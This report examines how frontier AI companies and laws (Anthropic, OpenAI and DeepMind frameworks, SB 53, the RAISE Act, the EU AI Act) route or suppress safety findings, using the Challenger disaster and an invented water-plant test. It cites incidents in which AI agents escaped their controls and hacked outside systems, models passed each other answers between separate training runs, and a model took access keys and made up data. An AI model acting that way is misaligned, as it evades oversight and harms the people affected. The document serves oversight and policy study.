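For AI, the public is in the owner's position, the company is in the worker's, and an outside evaluator is the supervisor. Silence about the water-plant finding was worth $30 million to the invented company. If its evaluator earns $2 million a year from the contract, the company can easily make silence worthwhile for the evaluator without offering a bribe. It can renew the contract or offer better access next time, and both sides can think of this as a good working relationship. A fine of $20 million for each serious finding would make matters worse by raising the value of silence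 to $50 million. Penalties for hiding a finding don't have this drawback unless the evaluator helps hide it so well that nobody ever finds out.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts payment to stop monitoring. The supervisor then has no findings to hide, so a duty to report findings would have no effect.

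Neither side can go to court to enforce a deal to withhold a finding, so such a deal works best between parties who expect to work together for years, such as a company and an evaluator that gets most of its income from that company. If several people hold the same finding and each has a separate duty to send it, the company has to persuade all of them to withhold it.

### Warnings that come to seem normal

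In everything above, someone knows that a finding is bad and chooses to hide it. Diane Vaughan expected to find this when she began studying the Challenger launch. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" to her. But in the National Archives she found that the people involved had consistently followed NASA's own procedures. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* concludes that the launch was a terrible mistake, not misconduct.

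In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how the damaged O-rings came to seem normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. A flight with damage was often followed by a flight with little or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Some of the damage arose in such unusual circumstances that they didn't expect it to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

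Before the Challenger accident, senior NASA officials depended on the project teams for both the data on O-ring damage and its interpretation. Each launch review accepted that the damage was tolerable, and the next review built on that conclusion. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA was organised hid how serious the problem was without anyone intending it. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for their funding and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

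The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of it damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew. A few days later, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it was the cause.

The safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 50, a risk almost nobody would accept, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been about 62%.

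Normalisation lowers the decider's estimate of p in the earlier inequality. Suppose several releases without incident lead the water-plant company to believe the chance of an attack is 0.1% when it is really 1%. It puts the expected harm at $20 million, less than the $50 million cost of the delay, so it would release the model even if it had to bear all the harm itself. Making it pay a larger share would not help. Nor would punishing concealment, because nobody there believes there is anything to conceal. A rule that let staff decide which findings were serious enough to report would also miss this one.

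Vaughan's account explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains the evening before the launch. She argues that individual secrecy cannot have been the cause, because everyone at NASA knew the history of the O-rings. But whatever Marshall's managers believed about the risk that evening, they withheld a specific objection that their superiors would have wanted to hear.

### When discretion is justified

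Deciders also have good reasons to want some control over what leaves the company. Most of these reasons justify withholding the contents of a finding from the public. Few justify withholding even a notice, and those few apply mainly to public notices.

The decider may know more than the monitor, as with the filter in the water-plant example. She can explain what she knows when she sends the finding on, so it isn't a reason to hide the finding.

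Findings can be wrong, and in the earlier example of a good safety team, about two thirds were. Publishing every finding immediately would scare customers with many false alarms, so it is reasonable to let the company check a finding before the public sees its contents. Announcing publicly that a finding exists while the company checks it could do similar damage, because sceptical readers will assume the worst about a finding they cannot see. A confidential notice to an office that expects most findings to be false alarms would do much less damage.

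Some findings would help attackers. A report on how a model took over a water plant partly explains how to do it again, and many reports of software flaws are similarly useful to attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) cites earlier research by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better, and who doubted that the benefits outweigh the risk of exposing them. But the paper also argues that as AI makes flaws almost free to find, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. If so, keeping a finding's contents secret delays attackers less than it used to.

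A decider can keep the details of a finding secret and still announce publicly that the finding exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company limited access to the model and shared details of unpatched flaws only with the people who could fix them. A specific notice can still give too much away. An attacker who reads "We have found a way around our monitoring system" learns where to look, so a safer wording would be "We have a serious security finding."

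The argument about rivals poses the most difficulty for public notices. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI company that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it may also lead a rival to speed up its own research. Although the warning contains no technical details, the rival can infer that the company is probably ahead, because dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models. In the model, companies with the biggest lead keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose.

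Ding reports that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. A notice contains about as much information as a rumour, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

Making public warnings compulsory could make a rival even more likely to speed up. In Ding's model, a rival partly discounts a voluntary warning because it knows that the most advanced companies often stay silent. If companies had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would have no reason to discount the warning, and in some cases where it now speeds up only some of the time, it would always do so. Defenders would also hear about more dangers, and which effect matters more would depend on how much they could do with the warnings.

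Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the company gives them only to prevent accidents, because it will then warn only when the protection outweighs the added risk from racing. This result can fail if the company gets outside rewards for warning, and presumably also if the law requires it to warn. In the model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often the rival speeds up after each public warning. So the fear of rivals can justify withholding a warning from the public, but not from a recipient who keeps it confidential.

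A decider could justify withholding a notice from every outsider only if it were dangerous to reveal that the finding exists and no available recipient could keep it secret. There may be such cases. But a company can benefit greatly from silence, so if it decides for itself which findings are too dangerous to mention, it will probably include too many. Someone else should make that judgement, even if it means telling one trusted official that the finding exists.

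Another objection is that people may look less hard for dangers if writing down a danger triggers a report, even a confidential one.

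## Where does a safety finding go inside an AI company?

Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that set out how they test for severe risks and who decides what to do about the results. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind made the water-plant finding, in which a new model took over a simulated plant in six of twenty attempts. Under each company's framework, the finding would reach senior people before the model's release, but it would not reliably reach anyone outside the company by then.

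### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), current since 8 July, the company's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. They collect criticism from colleagues and send it with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. They then share the decision, the report and the criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board.

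A safety researcher who wanted to delay the Friday release could therefore get her objection to the board, but the board would see it after the decision. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on Anthropic's argument that its model adds little danger because rivals' models impose similar risks anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

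Anthropic has to explain in each report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, so an override would leave some written trace. But the report does not have to include the internal criticism. A member of the public could read a careful argument for releasing the model and never learn that the safety team had asked for another month. This would be harder to hide from employees, because Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them.

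The public version comes out every three to six months and covers models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so a finding made just after that date could wait about seven months for the next report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner in two cases, and it judges for itself whether either applies. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, and it then publishes within 30 days.

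The water-plant result might not fit either rule well. The policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. The policy lets Anthropic choose whether to add other threats to a Risk Report, though the company has published a good deal about its models' hacking abilities elsewhere.

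Two features come closer to an outward channel. First, Anthropic tells readers of the public report about each redaction and, where it can, briefly explains why it was made. Second, Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version, but only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions hide something important to judging the risk. The reviewer may publish criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review in other cases, although that review may be private.

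Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns. Reports of breaches can go to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer can go to a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public.

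This system catches rule-breaking reasonably well, but overriding a safety finding is usually within the rules. If the chief executive and the officer consider the water-plant finding, follow every step and release the model anyway, the safety team has no breach to report.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, the company was still using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the company's Astra model as the first to reach "Critical", the framework's top level, for cybersecurity.

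Under the framework, automated tests come first. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

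OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's reasoning. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, also calls for a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Together, these records would contain most of what a later investigator would want to know about an override. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may summarise or redact them. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation if leadership rejects it.

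Any employee can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or a problem with how the company applies it. As at Anthropic, this helps less when leadership has followed the procedure but disagreed with the finding.

Incidents take a different route. OpenAI collects reports from automated monitors, employees, users and the press. Staff assess how severe each case is, investigate it, and then analyse whether the law or a voluntary commitment requires disclosure outside the company. The water-plant result would probably never enter this process, because it happened only in a simulation.

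OpenAI added a third route after outsiders discovered behaviour by its agents that it had not disclosed. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had written to. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

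OpenAI followed with its rules on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer, but OpenAI may publish an initial notice during the investigation. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the case to senior leadership.

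This is the most specific disclosure timetable in the three companies' own rules. OpenAI also says it leans towards publishing when it isn't sure that a case matters, which would help with dangers that staff have come to regard as normal. The six cases it released with the rules were unflattering. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to pass each other answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour within the last six months, so it may have noticed it late.

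But an overruled employee's last appeal is still to an executive of the same company, and OpenAI can drop the rules at any time. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. The rules also would not cover the water-plant finding, because the model did what the testers asked and the finding was about its ability to do so.

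A company also decides how hard to look for safety problems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. The new system checks every piece of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

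The company can also rearrange its monitoring layer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, relies on early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate before general release.

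Google DeepMind also aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a dangerous level and poses a serious public risk that it has not mitigated. This condition is weak because a company that has just approved a release has normally satisfied itself that it has dealt with the risk. If it overruled its safety team to approve the release, it would therefore also have no reason under this rule to tell anyone. For example, if the governance body accepted that a filter made the water-plant attack impractical, the government would hear nothing under this rule, even if the filter did not work.

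The table compares the companies' own rules, leaving aside what the law adds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can raise a finding? | Risk assessors; any employee can report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer | Testing teams; any employee can report a breach or flag misaligned behaviour | Testing teams, when a model reaches an alert threshold |
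| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| Must an override be written down? | The reasons for accepting the risk must be; staff criticism goes to the board | The advisory group's reasoning and the reasons for accepting the risk must be | The safety case must be |
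| Must anyone outside be told? | The public, every three to six months, with redactions; an outside reviewer in limited cases | The public, at major releases, with redactions; misalignment cases on a voluntary timetable | Governments, as an aim, if the company judges a serious risk unmitigated |

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the fullest comparison of such frameworks, scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

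The study's governance score covers escalation procedures, audit and board oversight, among other things. The median score was 20%. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75% and three others scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores look terrible partly because they measure AI companies against standards from industries like nuclear power, which has had decades to work out its procedures. But a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance and 54% overall, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap between the median and the best practice was wider for governance than for any other area in the study, perhaps because AI companies can borrow governance from other industries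 but have to invent much of their risk analysis.

The study measures whether a company has written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. It also predates Anthropic's third-generation policy and the two documents OpenAI added in 2026, so some scores would be different now. One of the criticisms in it still applies: companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to their most important promises, and often leave it unclear who can veto a decision. Anthropic's wording on public notice of confirmed breaches is an example, even though Anthropic scored highest.

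### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company that writes its own rules also interprets them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires that, before release, a model at that level have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and OpenAI released the model without the second kind.

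The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating a California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. The group interpreted the framework to mean that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also thought the requirement was clear.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

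OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that cannot pursue a goal for long is less likely to carry out an attack on its own, and the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one claim a company might make to show that a model is safe in this respect. But OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a research category, an area where it still needed to develop ways of measuring the danger, and had set no High threshold for it. On this reading, the safeguards depended on a second condition that OpenAI had not yet defined. If OpenAI meant that, it could have amended the framework before the release.

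The critics could make this argument because OpenAI had set out its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case nobody outside the company could see how it was applying its threshold. But the critics learned of the interpretation only once the model was out, and no outsider had a say in which reading was right. The same thing could happen at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and also helps decide on releases.

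### An auditor who reports to the board

The internal auditors Schuett proposes would provide a check independent of management. They would report to the board, and executives could not edit their reports.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have told the board before the release that the framework's wording and the company's plan did not obviously match. An auditor could also have compared the list of models OpenAI was testing with the list of models it was monitoring, and might have noticed that the model that later broke into Hugging Face was on only one list. Schuett adds that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

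He also warns that auditing slows work down, management can win the auditors over, and auditors who don't understand AI will miss things. An audit typically examines a process and might not look at a particular finding until months after the release.

When a board shares in a decision, the oversight loop stays closed even if the auditors are excellent and quick. Boards already share in some decisions. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives, and Anthropic's board must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Anthropic's Trust is more independent than an ordinary board and can open the loop by requesting an outside review, but it has no duty to do so.

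### Models that stay inside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

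OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

"Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and worried staff may be more willing than satisfied staff to talk to a reporter. Still, the public learned about the doubts from a news story, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge account. Neither company's framework requires it to report that its own staff have lost confidence in a model.

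Keeping the strongest models internal would also weaken existing disclosure rules. OpenAI ties its promise to publish test results to major deployments, so a model that never reaches customers might never have a public safety report. Its misalignment rules could still make individual cases of bad behaviour public. Anthropic's rule is stronger because its 30-day deadline applies to models in internal use. That period begins when Anthropic itself determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already written about.

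## What do laws and government agreements require AI companies to report?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI companies to report certain safety problems to a government office. A company cannot drop these duties as it can drop its own framework. But most urgent reporting duties apply only after people have been harmed. A dangerous test result usually reaches the government more slowly, in a summary that the company writes.

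How far each rule opens a company's oversight to outsiders depends on whether it requires reports of danger or only of harm, who decides which cases qualify, who receives the reports, and what the company loses by not reporting.

### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

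These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as a California Legislature analysis explains. The law as enacted recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
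- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify, because a conversation about gun violence does not fall into any of these categories.

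The definition also seems to exclude most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the definition. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

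Only the deception clause applies without any harm. If a model doing ordinary work forged its own activity logs to hide that it had copied passwords, its developer might have to report it. But the clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which is where safety teams look for it. The company can also dispute whether the behaviour was deceptive and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The OpenAI models that passed each other answers through an internal software store got around a barrier, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they had deceived anyone and made a catastrophe more likely.

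The water-plant result is not an incident under any of the four clauses, because nobody was harmed and the model did what the testers asked.

California's lawmakers considered a rule closer to a duty to report findings. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold. This requirement would have depended on which thresholds each developer wrote, and OpenAI has one for cyberattacks while Anthropic does not. According to a later Assembly analysis, further amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

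### When the deadline starts

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but only those they know about.

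New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, much less than 15 days, but that period starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. This is how Governor Kathy Hochul described the agreed rule in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Suppose a model does something alarming on 1 July, staff notice on 20 July, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 August that it was a critical safety incident. If "discovering" means noticing the event, California's deadline is 4 August. Under the memo's wording, New York's deadline is 23 August. A company that never reaches a conclusion would have no deadline in New York, although a regulator who found out about the event could dispute the company's good faith.

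Neither deadline makes companies detect incidents sooner. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

### What California companies send when nothing has gone wrong

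SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose some information about risks before any harm occurs. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

If the invented company releases its model on Friday, the water-plant test should therefore contribute to a public document by then, provided the company treated the test as part of a catastrophic risk assessment. But the company could write only that it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks and considered its safeguards adequate, without mentioning the six successes in twenty attempts. It may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading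 statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not write that the model had failed the attack.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This partly fills the gap left by company frameworks that promise test results only at release. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so companies have less reason to fear that a candid summary will help attackers or rivals. But the company still writes the summary, and it could leave a finding made just after one summary unreported until the next, three months later.

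A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. In the earlier example, keeping the water-plant memo private was worth $30 million to the company, so a $1 million fine alone would not make reporting more profitable, even if the company were certain to get caught. The bad publicity from a proven violation might matter more.

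### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act originally required developers to report a much wider range of events than it does now. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a reportable "safety incident" in the original text included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The 72-hour reporting period also started once the developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it could not have delayed reporting simply by putting off a final decision on whether one had.

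Hochul negotiated changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta write that New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition of an incident. So New York, too, largely replaced a reporting trigger based on danger with one based mostly on harm. The final text also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

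According to Davis Polk, reports in New York will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. A financial regulator may be a better recipient than an emergency agency because it has long experience supervising firms that are reluctant to disclose bad news. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, notes that a report must explain why the event qualifies as an incident and state whether it involved internal use of a model. It also notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Act, so a family harmed by an unreported incident would have to rely on the state to enforce it.

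Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states' laws share one template. The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in 2028. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

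LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results. An auditor could therefore make some problems public, such as a company's failure to run its own tests. But an annual compliance audit, like an internal audit, would probably come too late to warn about an imminent release.

Illinois's emergency management agency will also collect quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk starting in January 2028, according to Carahsoft (2026), a technology supplier to governments. A year later, the agency and the attorney general must publish their first annual report on critical safety incidents and developments in frontier AI safety.

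### Legal protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 gives some legal protection to a member of the safety team who takes the water-plant memo to the authorities.

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from disclosing information about a danger or violation, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and they can sue if the company retaliates.

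These protections cover danger as well as rule-breaking. The safety team could report the water-plant result under them if its members reasonably believed that the released model would put people in serious danger, even if the company had followed its procedures. Their protection would be less certain if they only thought that a month's delay was wise.

A programmer on another team who happened to see the memo would probably not be a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered employees either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had left open whether protections should extend to them. Parts of that report became SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 also doesn't protect employees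 who go to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account and Facebook's research.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company has to send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint, but the process does not send any information outside the company.

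Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the European Commission runs a tool for submitting them anonymously. An employee would have to point to a likely violation, and a company does not necessarily commit one by overruling its safety team. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of US senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people across the industry who report AI dangers or security flaws.

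### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Like most of California's definition, the Act's definition of a serious incident is based on harm. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

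Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for a first report based on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

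The chapter also contains the closest thing in these instruments to a duty to report findings before harm occurs. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, covering its risk assessment, test results and reasons for going ahead. It may redact the report only where national security law requires, and it can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version first. Every signatory must assess the risk of cyberattacks, so if the invented company had signed the Code, the AI Office should receive a fairly full account of the water-plant test around the day of release.

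Such a report is a kind of outward channel, because it goes to someone the decision-maker does not control and contains more than a published summary. But the company still does the testing and writes the report, which arrives so close to release that the AI Office would have little chance to question the decision beforehand.

Breaking the rules can cost much more in Europe than in the American states. The AI Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If staying silent is worth $30 million to the company, the expected fine would exceed that benefit once the chance of paying the maximum rose above 5%.

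The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and the first test of them has shown that it is unclear when a company must report. OpenAI reported to the office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Fischer and Presta explain that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

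By contrast, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about a security incident named after RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until that is clear, a company can report one incident and leave out another, and the office may struggle to prove that either choice was wrong.

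The AI Office can at least ask companies for more information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the office was pursuing both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacks at all. Even so, the AI Office can ask for more after a company's first account, though only on matters it has already heard about. The Office of Emergency Services cannot easily do the same with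 a quarterly summary.

### The White House Accord

According to Fischer and Presta, the United States has no federal law that clearly requires AI companies to report such breakouts. Instead, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a set of promises on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

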